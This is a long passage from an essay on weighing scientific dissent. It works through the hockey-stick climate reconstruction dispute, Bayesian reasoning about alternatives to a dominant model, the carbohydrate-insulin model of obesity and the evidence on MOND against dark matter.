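The objection to bristlecones would stand even if Mann's team had centred the data normally. In old age these pines can lose most of their bark and keep growing along one living strip. Their rings widened in the twentieth century, and some specialists suspect that extra carbon dioxide fertilised the trees. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), a review the US Congress requested, advises researchers to avoid "strip-bark" samples when reconstructing temperatures.

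In a post on Climate Audit (2006), McIntyre combined two concessions. Wahl and Ammann had found that Mann's method gives no meaningful result for the early fifteenth century without bristlecones, and the Council had said not to use such trees. He concluded that the original reconstruction had "no remaining wiggle room".

Wahl and Ammann draw the opposite conclusion from the same reruns, arguing that the bristlecones must carry real information about the climate because verification gets worse without them. They add that a tree need not track local temperature if it responds to a large-scale pattern that tracks temperature. But a reconstruction's RE score depends heavily on getting the difference between the late nineteenth century and the twentieth right. Trees that grew faster because of carbon dioxide would also show a difference in the right direction, so a better score is weak evidence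 that they were recording temperature. Later fieldwork by Matthew Salzer and colleagues (2009) somewhat strengthens the case for the bristlecones. They found that the growth surge was concentrated near the treeline and also appeared in trees with whole bark, which suggests warming more than fertilisation.

If the bristlecones are unreliable, the flaw matters for Mann's reconstruction of 1400–1449 and, by extension, of the centuries before. From 1450 on, the reconstruction passes verification without them, and its temperatures are about 0.13 °C higher on average. The versions for 1400–1449 that fail verification can't be used to support either side, even though they peak at only about 0.35 °C above the 1902–1980 average, well below late twentieth-century temperatures.

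### Verification statistics

McIntyre and McKitrick also claimed that the fifteenth-century reconstruction was statistically insignificant. Mann's team had reported an RE of 0.51 and treated anything above 0 as significant. When McIntyre and McKitrick calculated RE for their simulated hockey sticks, one in a hundred scored above 0.59, so they argued that 0.51 could have occurred by chance. Huybers found that they had not scaled the simulated series to match the variance of the thermometer record. After he scaled them, the threshold returned to about 0. McIntyre and McKitrick then ran a fuller simulation, with one fake hockey stick among 21 series of pure noise, and again reported high RE scores. A reader who can't repeat these simulations should probably treat the threshold as unresolved.

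Their other statistical point is stronger. They calculated a squared correlation (r²) of only 0.02 between the reconstruction and the thermometers in the verification period. The National Research Council's committee explains that RE can be high while r² is low because the reconstruction captured the change in average temperature between the two periods but failed to follow the ups and downs within the earlier one. Wahl and Ammann reply that the dispute is about half-century averages, for which the ups and downs matter less. That reasonably defends the claim about the late twentieth century as a whole, but not the claim that 1998 was the warmest year in a millennium, which needs a method that can distinguish one year from another.

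### What the 2006 reports concluded

The Council's committee accepted that the centring "tends to bias the shape" of reconstructions and did not recommend it, but thought that it had little effect in practice. They were more concerned that the curve before the sixteenth century depended strongly on trees from the Great Basin, the region of the bristlecones. They also found that researchers in the field had underestimated their uncertainties. Their confidence in the conclusions depended on how far back each one reached:

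| Conclusion | The committee's confidence |
|---|---|
| The last decades of the twentieth century were the warmest such period in 400 years | High |
| They were the warmest such period in 1,000 years | "Plausible", with less confidence before 1600 |
| The 1990s were the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year in 1,000 years | Lower still |
| Hemispheric or global averages before about 900 | Very little |

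Most of this is because the data are sparse. Fewer than 30 proxy series with yearly detail reach back beyond the year 1000, and few of those come from the tropics or the Southern Hemisphere. The National Academies' press release for the report, *High confidence that planet is warmest in 400 years* (2006), describes temperature reconstructions as one of several lines of evidence that humans are warming the climate, and not the primary one. The centring error made no difference to that conclusion either, and neither did the bristlecones.

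Weeks later, a second review came out, written by Edward Wegman, a statistician at George Mason University, and two colleagues for the chairman of another congressional committee. Climate Audit's *Wegman report released* (2006) notes that they worked unpaid. They found McIntyre and McKitrick's criticisms valid and compelling and concluded that Mann's analysis could not support the claims about the 1990s and 1998. The Council's committee had largely agreed about both the centring and those two claims. But Wegman's group did not recompute the temperature curve with the error corrected, so their report doesn't show how much difference the error made.

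### Reconstructions without the disputed step

Several other teams had published reconstructions by 2006, and most of them broadly agreed with Mann's. In Climate Audit's *NAS Panel #2* (2006), McIntyre objects that at least seven of these studies used bristlecones or the related foxtail pines, so their agreement was less impressive than it looked. Studies that share data can also share its errors, and the National Research Council's committee acknowledged this problem. But not every study used these trees. Rosanne D'Arrigo and colleagues used sites from Alaska and Labrador to Siberia and Mongolia, with none in the Great Basin, and still found the twentieth-century warming unusual since at least 1500. Borehole temperatures and glacier lengths, which don't depend on tree data, agree with the reconstructions back to about 1600.

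*Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations over the past two millennia* (Mann, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) used far more data and reported that recent warmth was unusual for at least 1,300 years, with or without tree rings. McIntyre and McKitrick replied in 2009 that the version without tree rings included Finnish lake sediments that modern farming and building had disturbed, and that the team had used them upside down. Mann's team had tested leaving out the sediments and leaving out the tree rings, but only separately. When they later left out both, the reconstruction passed verification only back to about 1500. The separate tests had made the result look more reliable than it was, because each still included one of the two doubtful sources.

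The largest effort since then is PAGES 2k, an international project that by 2017 had collected 692 proxy records from 648 places. In 2019 its members reconstructed global temperature over two thousand years with seven statistical methods, and all seven showed the fastest sustained warming in the late twentieth century. McIntyre still objects to how such projects choose their proxies. He argues that if researchers keep only the records that follow recent warming, random variations will cancel out in the earlier centuries and leave a hockey stick. The concern is legitimate, and using seven methods does not resolve it because they all start from the same records.

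The IPCC's sixth report (2021), which relied partly on this work, concluded with high confidence that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the last 2,000 years. This is stronger than the 2006 judgment of "plausible", partly because the data had improved and partly because the world had kept warming.

### Muller and Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, publicly sided with McIntyre and McKitrick in 2004 and later reviewed a draft of the National Research Council's report. He also doubted the thermometer record. Many weather stations stood near buildings or tarmac, and cities had grown up around others. The existing temperature series used only a fraction of the available stations and adjusted their readings. Any of these could have exaggerated the warming.

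In 2010 Muller set up Berkeley Earth to find out, partly with money from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who has funded opponents of climate policy. The team gathered records from more than 36,000 stations. Where a record showed a sudden jump, they split it in two instead of adjusting it by hand. They found that land temperatures had risen by 0.90 °C (±0.05) between the 1950s and the 2000s, close to what the other groups had reported. To test the effect of cities, they compared a reconstruction from very rural stations with one from all stations. For 1950–2010 the difference in trend was −0.10 °C per century (±0.24), so they found no sign that cities had inflated the global figure. In 2012 Muller called himself a "converted skeptic".

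Many stations are badly placed and cities are warmer than the countryside, as Muller had worried, but these flaws turned out to be immaterial to the global trend. Bias is also a less likely explanation for a result that contradicts the researcher's expectations. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had organised a survey of badly placed stations, said beforehand that he would accept whatever Berkeley Earth found, but then rejected the findings.

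Muller's project could not settle the argument over the fifteenth century, because it used thermometer records, which don't go back that far. In 2012 Muller also attributed nearly all the warming to humans, mainly because the temperature curve fitted the rise in carbon dioxide. Many climate scientists who agreed with his conclusion thought this argument was weak, and checking the stations had not strengthened it.

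### Two opposite errors

A flawed method can still give a correct answer, but some people treat any flaw as reason enough to dismiss the work. In his 2004 column, Muller wrote that the hockey stick was "an artifact of poor mathematics", although nobody had yet shown how much of the temperature curve came from the mathematics. Wegman told Congress in 2006 that a wrong method plus a correct answer equals bad science. That is a fair criticism of a paper, but anyone who wants to know how warm the Middle Ages were still needs to know whether the answer is correct.

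Others call a flaw immaterial before anyone has properly checked. McIntyre and McKitrick report that Mann's team acknowledged the centring in a 2004 correction and asserted that it had no effect on the results. In *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), Mann dismissed the charge that the centring had created the hockey stick. His team had also claimed, sounding just as sure, that their long-term trend was robust to leaving out all tree rings. Wahl and Ammann's reruns later showed that the centring had almost no effect on the hemispheric curve. But the claim about tree rings did not hold for the early fifteenth century, where removing just the bristlecones made the reconstruction fail.

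## How far a flaw in the dominant model supports the alternative

McIntyre told Huybers that he was not proposing a method of his own, but many dissenters do propose an alternative and present it as the natural replacement for the theory they have damaged. A real and material flaw makes the dominant model less probable. The critic's theory gains only part of the probability that the dominant model loses, because the rest goes to other rivals, including repaired versions of the dominant model and theories that nobody has thought of yet.

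### A calculation with three hypotheses

In an example with invented numbers, a reader gives the dominant model a probability of 85%, the critic's alternative 3%, and everything else 12%. The critic points out an anomaly, an observation that fits the dominant model badly. The anomaly had a probability of 0.2 if the dominant model is true and 0.8 if either of the other two is true. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior by the probability of the anomaly under that hypothesis and divide by the sum of the products, which is 0.29.

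| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the anomaly | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant model | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.170 | 0.59 |
| Alternative | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.08 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.33 |

The alternative is now nearly three times as probable as before the anomaly, but it is still about 92% likely to be false. Its odds against the other rivals to the dominant model are still 1 to 4, because the anomaly was equally probable under the alternative and under those rivals. More anomalies of this kind can't change those odds. A second one would lower the dominant model's probability to 26% but raise the alternative's to only 15%. Even if such anomalies ruled out the dominant model completely, the alternative would be only 20% probable.

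To do better, the critic needs evidence that is more probable under the alternative than under the other rivals. Suppose the alternative predicts a result that has a probability of 0.8 if the alternative is true and 0.2 otherwise. If the result occurs, the probability of the alternative rises from 8% to 27%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 2%, which is lower than before the critic found the anomaly.

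The 0.8 for everything else is a guess, because nobody can calculate how probable an anomaly is under an unstated theory. If the obvious repairs to the dominant model explain the anomaly poorly, a critic could reasonably argue that the figure might be 0.4. The alternative's odds against everything else would then improve to 1 to 2. But the critic has to examine the repairs to show this, and attacking the original model again won't help.

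### Losing an argument and meeting counterevidence

Critics often weaken an argument for the dominant model without finding any evidence against the model. Removing an argument only returns us to where we would have been without it. Suppose our reader's 85% confidence in the dominant model depended partly on a study that had doubled the odds in its favour, and the study turns out to be worthless. The odds fall from 17:3 to 17:6, so the dominant model drops to 74%. If the study had been equally strong evidence against both rivals, the alternative rises from 3% to about 5%.

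Moncrieff's objection to reasoning from the drugs' success only removes an argument for the serotonin theory, but the large genetic studies she cites are evidence against it. McIntyre and McKitrick's point about centring also removed an argument, without providing evidence that the Middle Ages were warmer than the present.

### Theories that nobody has proposed

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), objected to the common practice of believing whichever theory best explains the evidence. Scientists can compare only the theories that somebody has proposed, and the winner may be just the best of a bad lot. When a dissenter offers the only worked-out replacement, it can look like the obvious choice, even though the true explanation may be one that nobody has proposed.

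Peter Lipton replied that scientists use background theories to judge which proposal is best. If they judge well, as van Fraassen granted, those background theories must be roughly right. Scientists had chosen these theories from earlier sets of proposals, so at least some of those sets must have included a theory that was roughly right. This reply works well for sciences with a long record of successful theories, but it is less reassuring in a field such as nutrition, where specialists still dispute much of the background.

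Kyle Stanford made a related argument from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He showed that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence of their day about as well as their own and were later accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that the body's organs shed particles that collected in the reproductive cells. He does not seem to have considered that parents and children might be alike because both had developed from the same hereditary material. One reply is that scientists have probably now searched the possibilities more thoroughly than the Victorians did, because there are far more of them and they have better instruments. That is likely true, though extra researchers help less where decisive experiments are expensive or slow.

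Unconceived theories are a reason to be less confident in a consensus, but they are no reason to be more confident in a dissenter's alternative. They belong in "everything else", and any probability that we set aside for them comes out of both of the theories that we can name. (The same applies to modified gravity, which does not become the only option because physicists have failed to detect a particle of dark matter.)

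### What the critics of low-fat advice got right

In the late twentieth century, American health authorities advised people to replace some of the fat in their diet with carbohydrate. Two of the best-known critics of this advice are the science journalist Gary Taubes and David Ludwig, a physician who co-directs an obesity research centre at Boston Children's Hospital. They had good reason to say that the advice went beyond the evidence.

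The largest test came from the Women's Health Initiative, which randomly assigned 48,835 American women past menopause to a low-fat diet or their usual one. Women in the low-fat group attended 18 group sessions in the first year and quarterly sessions after that. They aimed to get only 20% of their calories from fat and to eat more fruit, vegetables and grains. *Dietary Fats and Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases* reports that after an average of 8.1 years, these women had lowered the share of their calories from fat by about 8 percentage points but had as much heart disease and stroke as the other women.

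The diet may have had other benefits. According to *Weight loss, diet composition and breast cancer incidence and outcome*, the low-fat group had 8% fewer breast cancers, a difference that could be due to chance, and significantly fewer deaths after breast cancer. A July 2026 analysis of the same trial, *Low-fat dietary pattern and dietary advanced glycation end-products intake*, repeats the finding on deaths. The women missed the 20% target, so a stricter diet might have done more for their hearts. But advice to a whole population has to suit the effort people will actually make, and these women had far more help than most people get.

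Official advice has since moved towards the critics. In 2015 the US dietary guidelines dropped their limit on total fat. The 2025–2030 edition, published in January 2026, recommends full-fat dairy and less refined carbohydrate and highly processed food, though it keeps the limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat. Taubes and Ludwig can fairly say they were early. However, someone could drop the limit on total fat because the type of fat matters more than the amount, or because low-fat diets had disappointed in trials, without having any view about what makes people fat.

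The Women's Health Initiative also does little to support the critics' own theory of obesity. The women in the low-fat group ate more grains and were not asked to lose weight, but they lost about 3% of their weight in the first year and kept some of it off for at least six years. If carbohydrate in general were fattening, we would expect them to have gained weight. Ludwig can answer that whole grains and fruit are not the carbohydrates he blames.

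### The carbohydrate-insulin model

According to the energy balance model, the dominant explanation of obesity, people gain weight by eating more energy than they burn, mostly because cheap, tasty, energy-dense food is always within reach. The carbohydrate-insulin model reverses cause and effect. In *The carbohydrate-insulin model*, which Taubes co-wrote, Ludwig, Aronne and colleagues (2021) argue that fat storage drives the overeating.

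The process begins with foods of high glycaemic load, such as white bread, potato products and sugary cereal, which contain a lot of quickly digested carbohydrate. Blood sugar jumps, and the pancreas releases a lot of insulin, the hormone that makes fat cells take up and hold on to fuel. A few hours after the meal, too little fuel is left in the blood for the other tissues. The person gets hungry and burns less energy, and both lead to weight gain. Ludwig, in *Weight loss*, compares this to a teenager's growth spurt, in which growing causes the extra eating rather than the reverse.

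Ludwig also lists anomalies. Since 2000, Americans have eaten the same number of calories or perhaps fewer and have become slightly more active, but obesity has risen by more than a third. He sees a field entering what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a crisis, when competing theories challenge the established one. But some of the anomaly may come from bad data, because people tend to misreport what they eat. Americans have also eaten less added sugar since about 2000, so the rise in obesity is also hard to explain with a theory that blames quickly digested carbohydrate.

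Ludwig, Apovian and colleagues, in *Competing paradigms of obesity pathogenesis*, admit that "eat less, move more" may instead have failed because the public never really took up the advice. Persistent obesity would therefore not be very surprising even if the energy balance model is right. It is also about as probable under many other theories as under the carbohydrate-insulin model. To tell these theories apart, we need cases where their predictions differ.

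| Situation | Carbohydrate-insulin model | Energy balance model |
|---|---|---|
| People cut either carbohydrate or fat by the same number of calories | Cutting carbohydrate removes more body fat | Similar fat loss |
| People swap carbohydrate for fat, with calories and protein unchanged | They burn more energy | Little or no difference |
| People eat as much as they like | They eat less on a low-carbohydrate diet | Intake depends on other things, such as calories per gram |
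| People who secrete a lot of insulin go on a diet | They do better on low carbohydrate | No particular difference |

### Body fat and energy expenditure

Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health ran several of the main tests on a metabolic ward, where participants live and eat only the food that the staff provide. Hall, Farooqi and colleagues disclose in *Reply to G Taubes, MI Friedman, and V Torres-Carot et al* (2022) that he had funding for these tests from the Nutrition Science Initiative, which Taubes co-founded. A wish to please this funder is unlikely to explain results that went against its position, and the same is true of Muller's results and his money from the Koch foundation.

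Hall, Bemis and colleagues (2015), in *Calorie for Calorie, Dietary Fat Restriction Results in More Body Fat Loss*, admitted 19 adults with obesity for two stays. In each stay they ate a normal diet for five days and then 30% fewer calories for six days. The whole cut came from carbohydrate in one stay and from fat in the other, in random order. Insulin secretion fell by 22% when participants cut carbohydrate and did not change significantly when they cut fat, yet they lost more body fat when they cut fat, 89 grams a day against 53.

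Taubes wrote in 2011 that "any diet that succeeds does so because the dieter restricts fattening carbohydrates". Hall and colleagues reject this, and their result refutes it, because people lost fat while eating as much carbohydrate as before. The result is weaker evidence against Ludwig's model. The low-carbohydrate diet still supplied 140 grams a day, whereas very-low-carbohydrate diets usually supply under 50, and people followed it for only six days. The team calculated fat loss from the fat people ate and burned, and their body scans were not sensitive enough to detect a difference between the diets. Their simulation predicted that the diets would differ by only about 3 kg after six months of perfect dieting.

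The next study lasted longer and used a ketogenic diet, which has so little carbohydrate that the liver turns fat into ketones for the body to burn. In *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet* (2016), Hall, Chen and colleagues gave 17 overweight or obese men a high-carbohydrate diet for four weeks, then a ketogenic diet with equal calories and protein for another four. The men spent two days a week in sealed chambers that measured how much energy they burned. Across all those days, they burned 57 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) more per day on the ketogenic diet.

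The team had chosen in advance to compare energy expenditure on the last two chamber days of each diet. Hall (2019), in *Mystery or method?*, reports that the difference was only 33 kcal and could have been due to chance. Expenditure had risen by about 100 kcal at first and then gradually fell back, although insulin stayed low.

The measurements from outside the chambers are less clear. The team used doubly labelled water, which lets researchers estimate energy use from how quickly marked hydrogen and oxygen leave the body, and at first reported a rise of about 150 kcal a day. In a secondary analysis, Friedman and Appel (2019) calculated that the men had burned 200 to 300 kcal more on the days they spent outside the chambers. (Friedman worked at the Nutrition Science Initiative.) Hall answered that they had not adjusted properly for the mix of fuels the men were burning. With his adjustment,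 the rise for all 17 men was 185 kcal, with a 95% interval from roughly −76 to 446. It fell to 59 kcal when he left out two men whose readings did not fit their food intake and weight, though he picked them out after seeing the data. Neither figure was statistically significant. The chamber results count against the model, but the doubly labelled water measurements are too imprecise to help either side much.

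### The trial that favours the model

The model's best evidence comes from a trial that Cara Ebbeling, Ludwig and colleagues published in 2018. For 20 weeks, they provided food to 164 adults who had just lost about 12% of their weight. The diets had the same protein but got 20%, 40% or 60% of their calories from carbohydrate, and the researchers adjusted the amounts to keep everyone's weight steady. People on the lowest-carbohydrate diet burned 209 kcal a day more than those on the highest, with a 95% confidence interval of 91 to 326.

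This result is impressive because it matches a numerical prediction. *Testing the carbohydrate-insulin model of obesity in a 5-month feeding study*, a later paper by the same group, gives the model's estimate as about 50 kcal a day for every 10% of calories moved away from carbohydrate. A 40-point difference would therefore give 200 kcal a day, almost exactly what the group found. An earlier crossover trial by Ebbeling's team, with 21 people and four weeks on each diet, had found a larger difference of about 300 kcal. But *Ketogenic Diet and Weight Loss* shows that the very-low-carbohydrate diet in that trial had 30% protein, compared with 20% in the low-fat diet, and people burn more energy digesting protein.

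One objection to the 2018 trial concerns its baseline. In its registration, the team promised to compare energy expenditure with a "baseline", and the published study used measurements taken just after the weight loss. According to *Discrepancies in the Registries of Diet vs Drug Trials*, the team specified this baseline in an analysis plan submitted in September 2017. A late choice may be sensible, since the trial was about keeping weight off, but readers can't rule out that another baseline would have given a smaller effect.

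Hall, Guo and Speakman (2019), in *Do low-carbohydrate diets increase energy expenditure?*, also cite an earlier meta-analysis of controlled feeding studies that found no meaningful effect. They check whether each participant's food intake, energy use and weight change were consistent, and question the data where they were not. The participants lived at home, so some may have eaten other food, which would make their measured intake wrong.

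Ebbeling's group reasonably objected to excluding participants after the fact. Hall calculates the discrepancy by subtracting a person's energy expenditure from their intake, then allowing for weight change. People with unusually high expenditure are therefore more likely to have a large discrepancy, and excluding them could shrink a real effect. But if someone seems to burn far more than they eat without losing weight, the measurement is probably unreliable. The trial should raise our confidence in the model, but by less than it would if the participants had lived on a ward.

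### Appetite

The model also has to explain why people overeat. In *Effect of a plant-based, low-fat diet versus an animal-based, ketogenic diet* (2021), Hall's team let 20 adults on the ward eat as much as they liked for two weeks on each diet, in random order. The low-fat diet had 75% carbohydrate and 10% fat, and the ketogenic diet roughly the reverse. A low-fat test meal led to about three times as much insulin in the blood as a ketogenic one. According to the model, people should have been hungrier and eaten more on the low-fat diet. All 20 ate less on it, by an average of 689 kcal a day, and they reported no more hunger.

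We can't tell from this trial why people ate less on the low-fat diet, because the diets differed in many ways besides their effect on insulin. The low-fat food had half as many calories per gram, and people on it ate three times as much fibre. The trial does show that high insulin after meals is not enough to make people overeat, at least over two weeks and when the food is bulky and high in fibre.

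### Whether the trials were too short

Ludwig complains that critics claim to have disproved the model with "small trials lasting two weeks or less". He argues that the body needs two or three weeks to adapt to less carbohydrate, so a short trial measures people who are still adapting. This objection would apply to Hall's trials of 2015 and 2021, and to most of the studies in the meta-analysis, half of which lasted under a week.

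The 2021 trial provides evidence for this. People on the ketogenic diet ate 312 kcal a day less in the second week than in the first, and the gap between the diets shrank to 544 kcal. Participants also went straight from one diet to the other, so they may have begun the second while still adjusting to the first. *Physiologic Adaptation to Macronutrient Change Distorts Findings from Short Dietary Trials* argues this from the trial's data, though only 16 of the 20 participants had agreed to share most of theirs. *Diet order affects energy balance in randomized crossover feeding studies* also found that the order mattered when the diets differed in carbohydrate and fat. The 689 kcal figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what would happen over months.

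One answer is that insulin acts quickly. In the 2016 study, insulin secretion, ketones and the mix of fuels the men burned all settled within the first week. If low insulin raises energy expenditure, it is unclear why the effect should take several more weeks to appear. The ketogenic phase also lasted four weeks, well beyond Ludwig's limit, and the extra expenditure was fading by the end. This isn't conclusive, because all the men ate the high-carbohydrate diet first and they were losing weight throughout, which tends to lower expenditure. But proponents who say the effect needs time to build up still have to explain why it shrank.

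A six-month drug trial tested the middle step of the mechanism. Acipimox makes fat cells hold on to their fat, as insulin does. In adults with obesity, it lowered fatty acids in the blood by 38%, but the participants didn't eat more, burn less energy at rest or gain fat. Ludwig can't dismiss this trial as too short, though a defender could say that glucose matters more, since the drug did not lower every fuel in the blood.

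DIETFITS, a year-long trial published in 2018, randomly assigned 609 adults to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet. *Proteomic profiles before and during weight loss* reports that participants attended 22 group sessions, cut fat or carbohydrate to 20 grams a day for the first eight weeks, and then added it back until they reached a level they could keep up. Nobody told them to count calories. *Beyond Calories* gives the average loss as 5.3 kg on low fat and 6.0 kg on low carbohydrate, a difference of 0.7 kg (95% interval −0.2 to 1.6). People who secreted more insulin at the start did no better on the low-carbohydrate diet, although earlier, smaller studies had suggested they would.

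Both groups in DIETFITS were avoiding processed carbohydrates, so the trial is a weaker test of Ludwig's claim that these are the main cause of obesity. According to *Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss*, later analyses found that glycaemic load fell in both groups, and that measures such as glycaemic load and added sugar predicted weight loss while the change in fat did not. Proponents of Ludwig's claim can fairly cite this, but the trial didn't randomly assign people within each group to lower their glycaemic load, and those who gave up sugar most strictly were probably following the rest of the advice more closely.

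In other long trials, low-carbohydrate diets had a small advantage. *Ketogenic Diets and Chronic Disease* cites a 2020 meta-analysis of 38 studies lasting 6 to 12 months, in which people on low-carbohydrate diets lost 1.3 kg more than people on low-fat ones. This result makes the diets a reasonable choice but doesn't show why they work. *Alternative Dietary Patterns for Americans*, a review favourable to low-carbohydrate diets, says researchers generally agree that ketogenic diets work mainly by making people feel full. Energy balance can also explain weight loss that comes from feeling full.

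Long trials have the opposite weakness from short ones. People at home drift from their diets, so researchers end up comparing two kinds of advice rather than two diets. A large trial that controlled the food for many months could settle much of the dispute. Ludwig says nobody has done the research needed for a definitive answer, and he is right to want it, but its absence is not evidence for his model.

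### Repairs on both sides

Hall did not think the 2021 trial confirmed the usual view. Some researchers had expected people to overeat on the ketogenic diet because fatty food has so many calories per mouthful, but the participants gained neither weight nor body fat on it. Hall said in The Hospitalist that both explanations of why people overeat "seem to be inadequate in our study". Anyone who had assumed that one of them must be right would have taken the failure of either as proof of the other.

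The energy balance model has also moved beyond simple calorie counting. Hall, Farooqi and colleagues (2022), in *The energy balance model of obesity*, describe a version in which the brain regulates body weight mostly below awareness, in response to hormones, nerve signals and the surrounding food. They accuse Ludwig and his co-authors of offering a "false choice" between the Ludwig group's model and a caricature of energy balance. The modern version can explain why dieters who rely on willpower regain weight. It also fits genetic studies fairly well, since the variants linked to total body fat act mainly in the brain, while those linked to insulin and fat cells have more to do with where the body stores fat.

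So it is important to define the dominant model before doing the calculation. If it means "people get fat because they don't control themselves", Ludwig has good evidence against it, and Hall's version belongs in the "everything else" category. If it means Hall's version, most of Ludwig's anomalies are much weaker evidence against it. A defender who switches from one definition to the other halfway through can make the dominant model seem to have survived every objection.

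The alternative can change in the same way. Hall and colleagues say that the 2021 version of the carbohydrate-insulin model no longer requires fat storage to be the primary cause of overeating, and that it has become a special case of energy balance. Ludwig and colleagues maintain that the two models still differ sharply. If Hall is right, the ward trials count less against the newer version, but it also gains less support when a distinctive prediction of the older one succeeds.

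With the invented numbers from the start of the section, the failure of the low-fat diet would leave the carbohydrate-insulin model with odds of 1 to 4 against everything else. If the result of the 2018 trial is three times as probable under this model as under its rivals, and the results of the 2021 ward trial and the acipimox trial are each a third as probable, the odds fall to 1 to 12. A reader who gives the 2021 trial no weight because it was short would put the odds at 1 to 4 again.

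## How to judge an alternative that succeeds in some tests and fails in others

The carbohydrate-insulin model predicted one trial's result almost exactly but did badly in others. Modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), which the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983 as an alternative to dark matter, has an even more mixed record. It predicts how stars and gas move in galaxies remarkably well but has trouble almost everywhere else.

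The outer parts of galaxies rotate too fast for the gravity of their stars and gas to hold them. Most physicists conclude that galaxies contain a lot of dark matter, which emits no light and makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Dark matter is also part of the standard model of cosmology, which explains how slight unevenness in the early universe grew into galaxies. Milgrom proposed instead that no matter is missing and that the laws of gravity or motion are different where accelerations are very small.

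### The rule for low accelerations

In MOND, Newton's laws hold wherever the acceleration is well above a constant, a0, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Famaey and Durakovic (2025), in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)*, give the rule for accelerations far below a0. If Newton's law gives an acceleration gN for the ordinary matter, the actual acceleration is

g = √(a0 × gN)

At a distance r from a mass M, gN is GM/r², where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Something moving in a circle at speed v has an acceleration of v²/r. Setting this equal to g gives

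v²/r = √(G M a0) / r, and therefore v⁴ = G M a0

The distance cancels, so the speed stays the same however far out one goes. For a galaxy with 6 × 10¹⁰ solar masses of ordinary matter, or 1.193 × 10⁴¹ kg, v⁴ is about 9.6 × 10²⁰ and v is about 176 km/s. Under Newton's law without dark matter, the speed would be about 92 km/s at 100,000 light-years from the centre and 46 km/s at 400,000.

Milgrom chose MOND's rule to make galaxies' rotation speeds level off, so the theory gets little credit for that. But the rule also implies that a galaxy with 16 times the mass of another rotates exactly twice as fast, whatever its size, and nobody had measured this in 1983.

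### What MOND got right

Astronomers first measured the relation between a galaxy's ordinary mass and its rotation speed in 2000. Desmond (2025) reports in *Modified Newtonian Dynamics*, a review of the observational evidence, that mass rises with speed to a power of about 3.5 to 4. If ordinary matter made up the same fraction of every galaxy's total mass, the standard model would give a power of 3. More detailed dark matter models come closer but predict a curve and a scatter in the relation that astronomers don't see.

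MOND also predicts a galaxy's whole rotation curve, which is its rotation speed at each distance from the centre, from its visible matter. The best evidence is the radial acceleration relation, which compares the observed acceleration at each point in a galaxy with the acceleration Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. The 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies lie close to a single curve with the shape MOND requires. They scatter around it by about 21%, or 8% after researchers adjust each galaxy's distance, tilt and stellar mass within the measurement errors. Such adjustments could make the relation look tighter than it is, but an independent survey found a scatter of about 11%.

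Tian, Lelli and colleagues (2026) extended the test to systems supported by random motions rather than rotation (*The Baryonic Faber-Jackson Relation and Fundamental Plane of Galaxy Groups, Elliptical Galaxies*). Among 153 dwarf galaxies and galaxy groups with low accelerations, mass rose as the spread of velocities to the power 4.19 ± 0.10, or 3.92 ± 0.10 with another fitting method. MOND predicts 4. In the standard model, dwarf galaxies and galaxy groups form in very different ways, so there is no obvious reason for them to follow the same relation.

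### Where MOND fails

Galaxy clusters are MOND's oldest problem. MOND leaves them short of mass by a factor of two to three, according to Case Western Reserve University's *ΛCDM and MOND compared* (2011), a scoreboard by the MOND researcher Stacy McGaugh that compares MOND with ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. In the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters collided, most of the ordinary matter is hot gas, but most of the mass appears to be with the galaxies, which passed through the collision as dark matter would have. Desmond adds that MOND's extra gravity is too strong in some clusters, and that only negative mass could correct this.

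The Solar System provides a more precise test. In the main versions of MOND, the Milky Way's gravity slightly distorts the Sun's field and should disturb Saturn's orbit. These versions predict a distortion of about 35 × 10⁻²⁷ per second squared, but tracking of the Cassini spacecraft gave (3 ± 3) × 10⁻²⁷. A sharper transition between Newtonian gravity and MOND would shrink the predicted effect, but fitting galaxy rotation curves requires a gentler one. Desmond puts the conflict at about nine standard errors.

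The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, varies slightly in temperature, and the strength of these variations forms a series of peaks when plotted against angular size. McGaugh used a model without dark matter to correctly predict the ratio of the first peak to the second. The same model predicted a third peak much lower than the one observed. The standard model fits all the peaks, but only after cosmologists nearly doubled their estimate of the density of ordinary matter. MOND has no cosmology of its own, but some relativistic theories that contain it can also reproduce the peaks.

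In *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (April 2026), Gallardo, Pardo and colleagues tested gravity between galaxy clusters and groups 30 to 230 megaparsecs apart (roughly 100 to 750 million light-years). Gas moving in a cluster slightly changes the temperature of background radiation passing through it, and the team used this effect to estimate how fast pairs approach each other. They found that gravity weakens in proportion to distance raised to the power 2.1 ± 0.3. The standard model predicts a power of 2, while MOND predicts 1, which the result disfavours at 3.3 sigma.

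### Why the tests on binary stars disagree

Wide binaries are pairs of stars thousands of times farther apart than the Earth and the Sun. They contain too little dark matter to affect their motion, so the standard prediction is Newton's. MOND predicts that they orbit about 20% faster. The boost is this small because, in MOND, the gravity of a system's surroundings, here the Milky Way, weakens the boost inside the system. This is called the external field effect.

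Researchers have used the same satellite data to reach opposite conclusions. Indranil Banik and colleagues found support for Newtonian gravity and rejected a standard version of MOND at 16 sigma, while Kyu-Hyun Chae rejected Newtonian gravity at 5.8 sigma. These figures can't both be right. Each accounts for random error but assumes that the researchers modelled their sample correctly, and the two sides disagree about whether they did.

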